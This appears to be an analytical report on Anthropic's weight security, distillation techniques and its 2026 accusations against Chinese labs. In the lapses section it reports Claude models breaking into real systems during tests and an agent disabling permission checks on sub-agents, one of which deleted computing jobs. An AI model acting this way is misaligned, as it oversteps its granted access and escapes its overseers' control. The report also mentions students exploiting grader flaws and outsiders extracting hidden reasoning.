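The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* lists the attackers that ASL-3 is meant to stop, including criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and state programs that use broad, untargeted techniques. It excludes state programs that target Anthropic specifically, for instance with new attack methods or by compromising an employee. It also excludes about ten private groups with similar abilities.

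It also excludes "sophisticated" insiders, a term Anthropic applies to anyone, regardless of skill, who has standing access to the systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. Until 14 May 2025, the policy excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The revision extended the exclusion to every employee who could get at the weights, whether or not a foreign state was involved. The standard roughly corresponds to RAND's SL3 for outside attackers but falls short of that level for insiders.

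Anthropic explained that ASL-3 exists to stop people with basic technical training from using Claude to make weapons of mass destruction. It reasoned that such people are more likely to get around the model's safeguards than to steal its weights, and that the few employees who could steal them add little to that danger. It also reasoned that the model would not make a capable state much more dangerous. These priorities are sensible for weapons risk. But ten weeks earlier Anthropic had told the White House that the theft of one model could undermine American export controls, and a targeted operation by a state is the most likely way that would happen. Anthropic was therefore asking for the government's help against a kind of theft that it had not publicly committed to stop.

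Anthropic has since rewritten the policy completely but kept the exclusions. Under the May 2025 version, a model that could dramatically speed up AI research would need at least protection against state-level attackers, and Anthropic would restrict its models if it could not provide the required safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4, effective from 8 July 2026, moves security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" into recommendations for the whole industry, and states that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, research much stronger ones and monitor its internal work closely. It still promises to delay development in certain cases, for example if it has a clear lead over all competitors.

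GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* identifies the company's main reason for the change as a collective action problem, in which less careful developers could take the lead if Anthropic slowed down to put protections in place and others did not. The problem is real, but it applies less to security than to other safety measures, because a company that protects its weights also protects its own investment.

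According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's account of a 186-page company report, Anthropic acknowledges that neither it nor any other frontier developer can stop sophisticated insiders or state attackers who chain together previously unknown software flaws. It expects the problem to get worse as it adds data centers, and it expects defenses against distillation and stricter customer checks to make stealing model weights more attractive by comparison. The public version lists ten security controls, but Anthropic removed its caveats about six of them, so outsiders cannot tell which are weak.

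In April 2026 Anthropic set out to build a small prototype of its workflows under extreme security, including networks cut off from the internet, and planned to finish the first phase by 15 May. In May it moved that deadline to the end of September to concentrate on ordinary security improvements, and said it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. On 19 October Anthropic (2026) reported that it had built the prototype but had put little work into the matching physical security. It also said it would soon run some models in isolated environments. It aims to complete "a strong majority" of a longer list of security improvements by July 2027.

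The company's securities filing, which became public in October 2026, describes the matter to investors in more general terms. Zhou (2026), in *The China Clause*, counts cyber threats among the China-related risks Anthropic discloses, along with export controls and limits on the customers it may serve. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls such filings "mostly repetitious boilerplate". A risk factor of this kind describes what could go wrong without implying that it has.

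### What the government has adopted

The White House's AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, adopts Anthropic's idea of an information-sharing center for AI threats and assigns it to the Department of Homeland Security. The plan also calls for agencies to collect and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects, and to work with leading developers against hackers and insider threats. It directs defense and intelligence officials to write standards with NIST for high-security AI data centers. These standards are narrower than what Anthropic wanted, because the plan presents them as a way to build data centers for military and intelligence work, while Anthropic trains and runs Claude in commercial ones.

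The plan had no clear counterpart to Anthropic's requests for faster clearances for laboratory staff, standards for confidential computing and the study of agentic models. Anthropic welcomed the plan on the day it came out and said that many of the plan's recommendations reflected its March submission. It described in detail the matches on energy, federal use of AI and model testing, but expressed only general approval of "security coordination". It objected to the administration's recent reversal of restrictions on the H20 chip.

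Congress acted on the purchasing idea in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which requires the Pentagon to develop security requirements for AI contractors that cover theft and insider threats. People outside the government have begun to write the kind of data-center standard that Anthropic wanted from NIST. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a first version, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in May 2026. They argued that AI data centers need their own rules, designed to reduce researchers' productivity as little as possible. A private standard cannot, however, provide companies with intelligence about who is attacking them.

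In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes going much further, with a national program to bring American AI systems up to RAND's highest security level. Anthropic's eight requests would cost far less but would leave laboratories well short of that level.

### Anthropic's own lapses

Several of the security failures that came to light in 2026 began with outside suppliers. In April, contractors at companies that label training data for Anthropic used a flaw in a data-collection platform to get an access key. The key let them use several models for about two weeks, including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public. According to the security blog, Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of learning of it, and the contractors did not access any model weights.

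A larger failure ran from May 2025 to April 2026, when the automatic filters that stop Anthropic's models from helping people make biological weapons were off for everyone who used Claude through the company's human feedback platforms. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that about 50,000 people had this access and that they had about 133 million exchanges. Anthropic had left the vetting of these people to its vendors, many of which could not have screened out even the less capable attackers the filters were meant to stop. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have caught. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it still had and found no worrying misuse.

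In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes them to a test environment that another company had misconfigured, leaving the models connected to the internet. The earliest incident happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar pointed out that Anthropic began reviewing its records two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, and that nothing suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the problem.

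In another case, an Anthropic employee gave an AI agent a loosely defined task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic was not logging the employee's use of AI, and staff found out because the jobs had disappeared.

No one has reported that a foreign state took weights or training methods in any of these incidents. The delays still matter for judging Anthropic's warnings, because a company that overlooked a missing filter for eleven months and its own models' break-ins for three could also overlook a careful spy. The lack of a reported theft is therefore less reassuring than it would be if Anthropic had found its mistakes quickly.

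Critics can fairly say that Anthropic should correct ordinary mistakes before it asks for classified briefings. An outside audit against a security standard, or a federal contract that required such an audit, might have led to the filters being turned back on, but a warning about Chinese hackers would not have. The lapses therefore strengthen the case for the standards and purchasing rules on Anthropic's list, and they are a reason for the government to attach conditions to the rest of its help.

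### Who pays and who benefits

Anthropic can afford its own guards and engineers. It has $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz's reading of the securities filing, so taxpayers have little reason to pay to protect its property. But Anthropic has mostly asked for things that money cannot buy, such as clearances and intelligence about foreign hackers. The public's stake in preventing theft is a much better reason to share intelligence with laboratories than to subsidize their security. Anthropic did not ask for such subsidies in its submission.

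Smaller developers could find the standards a burden. Anthropic expects a company that meets ASL-3 to have roughly 5 to 10 percent of its employees working on security. At a 40-person start-up, that means two to four people who would otherwise be building the product. A rule tied to federal purchasing would not apply to companies that do not sell to the government, but large customers and insurers often adopt such rules for their own contracts, which gives companies that already comply an advantage. Anthropic's policy calls for sparing smaller developers unnecessary compliance work. A simple way to do this is to base requirements on a model's capabilities, since an intelligence service has little reason to steal a weak model. Developers of open-weight models do not need to keep their weights secret, though they may still have unpublished methods to protect.

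Closer ties with intelligence agencies would also make Anthropic's claims harder to check. Executives who receive classified briefings can say that the danger is greater than they are free to explain, and the public would have to trust them, as it already has to trust the agencies. Closer ties would also increase the government's influence over the company, which was already clear from the restrictions on Mythos and Fable in June 2026. If Anthropic depended on federal agencies for warnings, it would have even more to lose in a dispute with the government.

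These arrangements also matter to customers. Anthropic proposed channels for telling American intelligence agencies about malicious use it observes of its models, "especially by foreign actors". By August 2026 the company was moving toward keeping records of the use of its most capable models for 30 days, including for customers whose contracts had promised that it would keep nothing. Keeping records longer helps investigators connect requests that look harmless individually, but it also gives the company more to hand over. Foreign businesses would want to know what Anthropic may pass on about them and who checks that it stays within those limits, but the submission set none.

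## How one model is trained on another's outputs

Security standards and staff clearances do little to prevent distillation, because it needs only the replies that Anthropic sends to its customers. Those replies contain much less information than the original form of distillation requires, so developers have had to find ways to train on text alone.

### Matching the teacher's probabilities

In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Hinton, Vinyals and Dean gave distillation its name and standard form. They worked at Google and wanted to transfer the knowledge in a large, slow model to one small enough to serve many users. They observed that the probabilities a trained model gives to wrong answers contain useful information. Shown a picture of a BMW, a model may give "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but one still many times higher than it gives "carrot". A student model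 trained on all of the teacher's probabilities therefore also learns which things resemble each other, which it couldn't learn from the label "BMW" alone.

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Before each one, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, applied the method to machine translation by comparing the two models' probabilities at each word. The loss, which is the number that training tries to reduce, is as follows for one position in the text:

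*L* = −(*q*₁ ln *p*₁ + *q*₂ ln *p*₂ + … + *q*ₙ ln *p*ₙ)

Here *n* is the number of words in the vocabulary, *q*₁ and *p*₁ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for the first word, and so on for the other words. ln is the natural logarithm. Training changes the student's weights, and therefore the values of *p*, while the teacher stays fixed.

Suppose the text so far is "She poured the tea into a" and the vocabulary has only three words.

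| Next word | Teacher (*q*) | Student (*p*) | −*q* ln *p* | Push if the student sees all probabilities | Push if it sees only "cup" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.485 | +0.20 | +0.50 |
| mug | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.402 | +0.05 | −0.20 |
| shoe | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.060 | −0.25 | −0.30 |

The loss is the sum of the fourth column, about 0.95. It falls to its minimum, about 0.75, when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The last two columns show how strongly, and in which direction, training pushes the student's score for each word. Training on the teacher's full probabilities raises the score for "mug" slightly, because the teacher gives it a slightly higher probability than the student does. Training only on the teacher's output, "cup", lowers the scores for both "mug" and "shoe", even though "mug" is a good answer.

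Hinton and colleagues also used a setting called temperature, *T*. A model first computes a raw score *z* for each word and then makes the word's probability proportional to *e* raised to the power *z*/*T*. At the usual *T* = 1, the teacher's probabilities in the example are 70, 25 and 5 percent. At *T* = 2 they become about 54, 32 and 14 percent, so the unlikely words have more influence on training. Where the correct answer is known, the full loss mixes two parts:

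*L* = *αT*² *L*(soft) + (1 − *α*) *L*(correct)

*L*(soft) is the loss above, with both models at temperature *T*. *L*(correct) is the negative logarithm of the student's probability for the correct answer at *T* = 1. The number *α*, between 0 and 1, sets the relative weight of the two losses. Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results with much less weight on *L*(correct). They multiplied *L*(soft) by *T*² because a higher temperature reduces its effect on training by about that factor.

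In their test on handwritten digits, a small network made 146 errors after ordinary training, and a large one made 67. The small network made only 74 when it also learned to match the large one's probabilities. In another run, the small network saw no 3s during training but still recognized 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test, after the researchers corrected a setting that made it guess "3" too rarely. It had learned about 3s from the low probabilities the large network gave to "3" for images of other digits.

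### Training on text alone

An outsider usually cannot compute this loss, because it requires the teacher's probability for every token at every position. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, a guide for customers who use OpenAI's software to reach Claude, lists the request for probabilities as a setting that has no effect. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) explained how to get the probabilities of up to five of the most likely tokens at each position, out of a vocabulary of roughly 100,000. Different companies' models also tend to divide text into different tokens, so even a complete list of the teacher's probabilities would not correspond exactly to the student's tokens.

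Kim and Rush provided the usual substitute. The teacher writes out a reply, and the student trains on it as if a person had written it:

*L* = −(ln *p*(*y*₁) + ln *p*(*y*₂) + … + ln *p*(*y*ₘ))

*y*₁ to *y*ₘ are the *m* tokens of the teacher's reply. Each *p*(*y*) is the probability the student gave that token after reading the request and the earlier part of the reply. If the student gave "cup" a probability of 0.5, that token adds about 0.69 to the loss. *SODA* (2026), a paper on distilling closed models, treats this as the standard method and names Claude and GPT-5 as models that give outsiders only text.

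With enough text, an outsider could in principle recover the probabilities. If someone asked the teacher for the next word 1,000 times, it would answer "cup" about 700 times, "mug" 250 times and "shoe" 50 times. Training on all 1,000 answers would give the same average loss, 0.95, as training on the full list of probabilities. Few developers would pay for so many answers, and long replies rarely repeat. In Kim and Rush's German and English experiments, the teacher gave a single translation an average probability of only 1.3 percent. Training on single translations still worked, and for English to German it worked better than matching probabilities word by word, so the lack of probabilities is a smaller obstacle than the formulas suggest.

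### Copying answers

Suppose a function in a billing program adds one month to a date and crashes on 31 January because 31 February does not exist. A developer wants its model to fix bugs like this and has access to a stronger model.

The simplest approach is to send the teacher the function and a description of the crash, save the corrected code, and train the student to produce it from the same request. After thousands of such examples, the student can learn common repairs, such as using the last day of a shorter month, as well as the layout and naming conventions of good code.

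To make the correction, an AI agent would open the file, reproduce the crash, edit the function and run the program again, and each step may be a separate exchange. Lù and Reddy (2026), in *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to teach a small model to operate websites. The teacher's 2,322 successful attempts became 16,353 training examples, about seven per attempt. The number of exchanges can therefore be several times the number of tasks.

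Copying a teacher model's outputs has weaknesses. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) points out that a teacher's text mixes its decisions with its phrasing and tone, and that a small student spends effort learning both. The student also learns only from situations the teacher encountered. If the student edits the wrong file, examples of flawless repairs do little to help it recover.

### Copying reasoning

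A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. For the date bug, a trace might start with the fact that the function changes only the month number. It might then include the option of moving the date to 3 March, the reason for rejecting it (other code bills customers on the last day of the month), and a check that December still leads to January. The corrected code would not show the rejected option. A student trained on the trace can learn to look for such cases in date functions and elsewhere.

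Lù and Reddy tested how much the teacher's reasoning traces contributed to the student's improvement. The student completed 31.0 percent of tasks on a web-use test before training and 41.5 percent after training on the teacher's reasoning and actions. When trained on the actions alone, it completed only 33.6 percent, so about three-quarters of the gain disappeared. But a student trained without reasoning traces may also act without thinking first, and the experiment does not separate that effect from what the traces teach.

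Traces also save a developer work. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which introduced o1, credited reinforcement learning with teaching the model to correct its mistakes, break down difficult steps and change its approach. According to *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* (2026), developers typically prepare a model for reinforcement learning by training it on worked traces with correct answers. A developer that already has another model's traces can skip much of the work of producing that first set. But the traces may pass on faults, since student models also copy needlessly long reasoning. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) adds that a teacher's written reasoning is not ground truth, so a correct answer may come with a poor explanation.

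OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning from the start and showed users a summary instead. It cited user experience, competitive advantage and the chance to monitor the model's thinking. OpenAI argued that monitoring requires a model to reason freely, so it could not train the reasoning to follow its policies, and it did not want to show users reasoning that had not been trained this way. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the programmer Simon Willison took "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI did not want others to train models on reasoning it had invested in. As someone who builds software on such models, he was unhappy with the decision.

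Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, but the Claude 4 models return a summary, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*. *Thinking*, part of Anthropic's developer documentation, explains that no setting now returns the raw text and that a different model writes the summary. Many recent Claude models leave out even the summary unless the customer asks for it. Anthropic gives "preventing misuse" as a reason for summarizing. Customers still pay for the full reasoning, though they cannot inspect it when something goes wrong. Some developers have tried to obtain Claude's hidden reasoning anyway, and Anthropic reports that some succeeded.

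### The teacher as grader

In reinforcement learning, the student makes several attempts at a task, a person or program scores them, and training makes the better attempts more likely. Automatic tests can score attempts to fix the date bug. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, gives this as the reason programming suits reinforcement learning so well. But tests cannot easily check whether the code is clear or the explanation accurate, and many tasks outside programming have no tests. A stronger model can do the scoring in these cases, and Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, among others, of using Claude as a judge.

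Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, described a detailed version that needs only the teacher's text. The teacher first compares its own answers with the student's attempts and writes a list of criteria, each with a weight. It then checks every attempt against the list without knowing who wrote it. The reward is the weight of the criteria the attempt meets, divided by the total weight:

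*r* = (*w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*v*ₖ) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₖ)

Here *k* is the number of criteria, each *w* is a weight, and each *v* is 1 if the attempt meets the criterion and 0 otherwise. For the date function, the criteria might be that 31 January leads to the last day of February (weight 5), that leap years work (4) and that December leads to January (3). An attempt that meets the first and third criteria scores 8/12, or 0.67. One that meets only the third scores 3/12, or 0.25. Training favors the higher-scoring attempt, even though neither is fully correct.

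In one of Hong and colleagues' examples, the student had to solve an equation that has no solution. One attempt was partly right, and another made up a derivation and guessed 337. The attempts scored 0.77 and 0.23 when graded on the criteria, a much wider gap than the 0.70 and 0.55 they got from a single overall grade.

On four mathematics tests, this method worked better than matching the probabilities of the same open-weight teacher, probably because those probabilities measure how familiar a solution looks rather than whether it is correct. Given one correct and one incorrect solution, the criteria ranked the correct one higher about 90 percent of the time. The teacher's probabilities did so only 35 percent of the time, worse than chance. These results are for mathematics, where correctness is unusually clear.

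In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) rewarded the student more directly for resembling the teacher. They trained a separate model to tell the two models' replies apart and rewarded the student for replies that passed as the teacher's. Hong and colleagues found that this approach helped much less in mathematics than explicit criteria did.

Grading lets a student improve on its own attempts, and the teacher may be able to recognize a good repair that it would not have written. But the student may learn to exploit flaws in the grading, for example by adding confident comments to broken code. Grading also takes many exchanges, while copying an answer takes only one. Hong and colleagues used four teacher answers and eight student attempts per problem, which required at least 13 exchanges with the teacher: four for the answers, one for a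 list of criteria and eight for grading. The same number of exchanges can therefore yield very different amounts of training material.

### Tasks and test environments

A teacher can also build the exercises. For the date bug, it might take a working billing program, introduce the error, write the instructions and set up a computer environment to run the program in. It would then write a correct solution, to show the task is possible, and tests for 31 January, leap years and December. The student can attempt the task hundreds of times, and the tests score each attempt without further requests to the teacher. The student doesn't need to see the teacher's solution, so it has to find its own, which may be better. Anthropic says that Zhipu had Claude write tasks, solutions and tests.

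The tests are the weak point of this pipeline. *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026) describes a similar one and warns that tests written after the reference solution can fit it too closely and reject other valid solutions. In the example, the tests might fail a good repair because it gave a new function a different name. The student would then learn to guess the teacher's choices rather than to fix the bug.

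Developers have other sources of exercises. *CodeMidas* (2026), by researchers at Xiaomi and three universities, describes how AI agents turned 3,185 open-source codebases into 5,545 training tasks. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) draws on public code and on programming sessions from employees and partners, and reports that DeepSeek's own model is beginning to construct training tasks, though far from perfectly. A stronger teacher may write harder tasks or more reliable tests, but a large supply of exercises does not show that a developer got them from Claude.

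One teacher can do several of these jobs. In Lù and Reddy's experiment, Gemini wrote the tasks, carried them out and judged the results. When Lù and Reddy kept the attempts Gemini had judged to be failures in the training data, the student's score fell from 41.5 to 37.0 percent, even though it had more examples to learn from.

### Permission and accident

A company that distills its own model, as Google does to make Gemini Flash, needs no one else's permission. It also has the model's weights, so it can train the new model to match the original's full output probabilities, as Hinton and colleagues did.

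Outside developers can have permission too. In October 2024 OpenAI introduced a tool that let customers save replies from its stronger models and use them to train its cheaper ones. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 under a license that expressly allows others to distill it. The owner consents in these cases, but the training can be identical to that in the disputed ones.

A developer may also train on another model's text by accident. Language models learn from enormous collections of web pages, and since 2022 many of those pages have contained text copied from chatbots. In December 2023, xAI's model Grok refused a user's request by citing OpenAI's policies. Igor Babuschkin, an engineer at xAI, explained that the web was full of ChatGPT's outputs and that the company had accidentally picked some up. A model that calls itself Claude may likewise have learned the name from web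 pages, so the name alone is weak evidence of distillation.

Model output that ends up in training data by accident is also less useful than replies a developer requests. It is scattered, often lacks the original prompt and rarely includes a full reasoning trace. A model could pick up another's stock phrases from it, but would be much less likely to learn a difficult skill such as repairing large programs.

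Public datasets of chatbot conversations are harder to classify. LMSYS-Chat-1M, released in 2023, contains a million conversations with 25 models, including versions of Claude. A developer that downloads it knows that models wrote the replies, but can train on Claude's replies without ever sending Claude a request. If copies also appear on ordinary web pages, another developer may train on the same text without noticing, and it would be hard to tell from the finished models which developer had known.

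## Anthropic's accusations against Chinese developers in 2026

Anthropic based its accusations on its own records of requests to Claude and on what it inferred from them about the senders. It made the accusations in February, June and September 2026, and reported more exchanges each time.

### February: DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax

On 23 February, Anthropic accused three developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek was the best known of the three in the United States, but it accounted for less than 1 percent of the total.

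According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude write out its reasoning for a range of tasks and grade answers against lists of criteria. In Hong and colleagues' experiment, such grading took at least 13 exchanges per problem. At that rate, 150,000 exchanges would cover about 11,500 problems. Anthropic said DeepSeek also asked Claude for inoffensive ways to handle questions about dissidents and party leaders. It thought DeepSeek probably wanted to use these to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored subjects.

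Moonshot's requests concerned programming, data analysis, images and agents that operate a computer. In a later phase, Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. MiniMax concentrated on programming and coordinating software tools. Anthropic detected that campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new version of Claude within 24 hours of its release. Anthropic gave no start or end date for any of the three campaigns.

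### June: the letter about Alibaba

Anthropic made its next accusation in a letter dated 10 June to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee. The committee oversees export controls and was about to hold a hearing on AI. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic made the same accusation to White House officials.

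The letter covered the period from 22 April to 5 June. In those weeks, Anthropic counted more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts, Freifeld reported. The requests were mostly about software engineering and tasks that a model carries out over many steps. Anthropic called the campaign "the largest known distillation attack on Anthropic to date", Quartz (2026) reported. Constantin noted that this was the first time Anthropic had accused a major Chinese conglomerate.

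Anthropic attributed the campaign to operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI laboratory, Qwen, a more cautious claim than saying Alibaba ran it. Anthropic also argued that distillation would help China match the abilities of Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most restricted model. In September, Anthropic wrote that it had seen no attempt to distill Mythos Preview itself, so the argument depends on how closely a developer can match those abilities by copying weaker Claude models.

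### September: seven developers

Anthropic made its third round of accusations on 10 September, in the last chapter of a long report on misuse of Claude. This time it named seven developers and described in more detail what each had done.

Anthropic accused Alibaba of collecting the reasoning of two versions of Opus, a line of large Claude models, and using it to train three generations of Qwen. It said Alibaba's staff had also used Claude to build software for developing models and to study how to design them. It accused Zhipu, known outside China as Z.ai, of using Claude to clean up reasoning that Zhipu had already extracted, to make it better training material. It also accused Zhipu of copying another American laboratory's model to improve at hacking tasks, and of using Claude to grade that model's answers.

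Xiaomi, the phone maker, allegedly saved users' conversations with its MiMo models, then ran them through Claude to produce training data. It had offered one MiMo model free for a trial period, and most of the requests to Claude began as the trial was ending. Anthropic wrote that Xiaomi "may have" planned the offer to attract conversations worth copying. But Xiaomi could have offered the trial to gain users and only later thought of using the conversations.

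Anthropic gave no exchange counts for SenseTime or MiniMax. SenseTime, which had allegedly bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, allegedly also used Claude to start and monitor training runs. Anthropic accused MiniMax of setting up a reseller through a shell company that hid MiniMax's ownership. The reseller offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, so Anthropic inferred that it existed to harvest conversations. That inference is fairly weak, since people in China can easily get Chinese models and would pay a reseller mainly for American ones. The hidden ownership is more suspicious, but Anthropic did not name the shell company, so outsiders cannot look up who owns it.

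### Why the figures do not add up to a trend

| Disclosure | Developer | Exchanges | Period | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | over 150,000 | not stated | unknown |
| February | Moonshot | over 3.4 million | not stated | unknown |
| February | MiniMax | over 13 million | not stated | unknown |
| June | Alibaba | over 28.8 million | 22 April to 5 June (45 days) | 640,000 |
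| September | Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| September | Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| September | DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| September | Zhipu | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| September | Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

The daily averages come from dividing each total by the length of its period, taking May to July as 92 full days.

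Alibaba's two totals both include 1 May to 5 June, so they cannot be added. If the exchanges reported in the June letter were spread evenly, about 23 million of the 28.8 million fell in those 36 days and are probably also in the September total. The combined figure for 22 April to 31 July would then be about 157 million, not 180 million.

Alibaba's daily average rose from 640,000 requests to 1.6 million between the two disclosures. The total grew fivefold, but the second period is twice as long. There are two possible explanations for the higher daily average. Alibaba may have sent far more requests after 5 June, which would mean that the campaign grew after Anthropic complained to the Senate. On the even-spread assumption, it would have averaged about 2.3 million a day from then until the end of July, which is possible but close to the peak of nearly 3 million that Anthropic reported. Alternatively,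 Anthropic may have become better at detecting the campaign, gone back over its records and attributed more of May's traffic to Alibaba than it had in June. Daily counts would show which explanation is right, but Anthropic published only the peak.

DeepSeek's total was about 80 times higher in September than in February, but nobody outside Anthropic knows what period the February figure covers. The September figure covers only two weeks. If Anthropic picked DeepSeek's busiest two weeks, the average overstates its normal activity. If Anthropic could identify DeepSeek's requests only during that time, the total leaves out any requests made before or after.

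Zhipu's total may also overstate how much new training material it gained. Anthropic attributed more than 3 million exchanges to Zhipu over ten days in June and wrote that Zhipu used most of them to clean reasoning it had already collected. But in the same passage, Anthropic counted only 770,609 exchanges, about a quarter of the total, that passed through Zhipu's cleaning program, and it did not explain the difference. The table also omits the records that SenseTime allegedly bought.

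### Access through proxy services

The developers allegedly reached Claude through proxy services, also called transfer stations. Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* explains that a customer only has to change one setting in a program to send requests to the reseller's server abroad instead of Anthropic's. The customer can pay through a Chinese app such as WeChat or Alipay. Anthropic sees the reseller's network address, not the customer's.

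Resellers usually charge one yuan, about 14 American cents, for usage that costs a dollar at Anthropic's prices. Some open many accounts to collect the free credit for new customers, or divide one $200 subscription among several people. Others buy accounts opened with stolen cards. Qian could not establish how common the stolen cards are, so "fraudulent account" may cover anything from a false address to a serious crime. Chinese developers also said that resellers use low prices to attract customers and make their real profit by selling records of the customers' conversations. Qian could not verify who buys these records, but SenseTime was one of the buyers if Anthropic is right about the company.

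Different businesses supply the accounts, the foreign phone numbers and the people who pass identity checks, so a reseller can replace a banned account within hours. Anthropic described the same resilience in February, reporting that one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic did not say whether these were among the 24,000 accounts it linked to the three developers. If they were, most of the 24,000 belonged to a reseller with many other clients, and the total is a poor measure of the size of the developers' own operations.

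Spreading requests over many accounts makes each account look ordinary. The Alibaba campaign in the June letter works out to about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a single programmer could easily produce. On the peak day that Anthropic reported in September, the average was about 860 exchanges per account. That rate is much more conspicuous, though a person running several AI agents might also reach it.

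Qian criticized Anthropic and the White House for treating proxies as something a few Chinese laboratories had designed for distillation. The market is much larger, and serves students, professors, hobbyists and technology workers who just want a better model. *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* also describes transfer stations as a service for start-ups and other professional users. The criticism is partly fair. Anthropic acknowledged in February that these networks carry unrelated traffic, but it did not estimate how much, and readers could easily conclude that the accounts existed only for distillation.

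Researchers outside the Chinese developer market use proxies too. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 17 such services in the code behind 187 academic papers, many of them by authors in China. Anonymous individuals ran 15 of the services. The team then tested three popular services that claimed to offer models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. They sent chosen questions to 24 model offerings and compared the replies with those of the official models. Eleven failed the check. On a medical exam, one of Google's models scored about 84 percent through Google's own service and about 37 percent through the proxies.

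Zhang and colleagues did not test Claude, but their results suggest that conversations a developer buys from a reseller may contain text from a cheaper model under Claude's name. Anthropic's counts do not have this problem, because they include only requests that reached its servers.

### Customers' requests passed to Claude

In September, Anthropic claimed that Moonshot and DeepSeek had sent some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's replies as coming from their own models. Anthropic reported that Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests over ten days, most of them to Opus, through 5,380 accounts that appeared to be mainly in Singapore and Japan. Moonshot allegedly saved at least some of the exchanges and extracted Claude's reasoning from them for training. DeepSeek allegedly looked for customers who were using its models through outside programming tools, including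 Anthropic's Claude Code, and forwarded requests from some of them.

Unlike the other two companies' customers, Xiaomi's allegedly still received answers from Xiaomi's model, and Claude processed the conversations afterward. In all three cases, customers' data ended up with an American company. Anthropic's examples include police software developers, a person handling data for an agency of Russia's defense ministry, and an engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company who exposed working passwords. One Kimi user, who Anthropic thought was likely affiliated with the Chinese military, was analyzing surveillance footage of one person. These detailed descriptions suggest that Anthropic's investigators read the requests closely.

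By forwarding a request to Claude, a developer would give the customer a better answer and obtain Claude's response to a real task, and such tasks are hard to invent. Opus is expensive at list prices, but a reseller's discount or stolen access would make it much cheaper.

Anthropic wrote that Moonshot forwarded the requests "silently", but also that it did not know whether Moonshot had told its customers. It thought DeepSeek had probably not told its customers. In the Taiwanese report *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑*, 林 (2026) wrote that Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg and DeepSeek did not reply outside office hours. 林 treated the accusation as unproven and distinguished training on Claude's answers from serving them to customers. A model trained on Claude's answers can work without Claude afterward, while a service that forwards requests needs Claude for every forwarded answer.

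Nobody has published the share of requests that these services forwarded to Claude, so how much they depended on it is unknown. Moonshot's 300,000 requests come to about 30,000 a day. At that rate, it would have forwarded about 2.8 million from May to July, or 12 percent of the exchanges that Anthropic attributed to it. Anthropic did not say whether its total for Moonshot includes forwarded requests.

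The claim also affects how people judge Chinese models, because someone who tested Kimi through Moonshot's website may have been testing Claude some of the time. Tests on a downloaded copy would be unaffected, and both Moonshot and DeepSeek release model weights. Outsiders could compare a downloaded copy with the online service, using checks like those of Zhang and colleagues. But they could easily miss the forwarding unless they sent many requests and resembled the customers whom DeepSeek allegedly selected.

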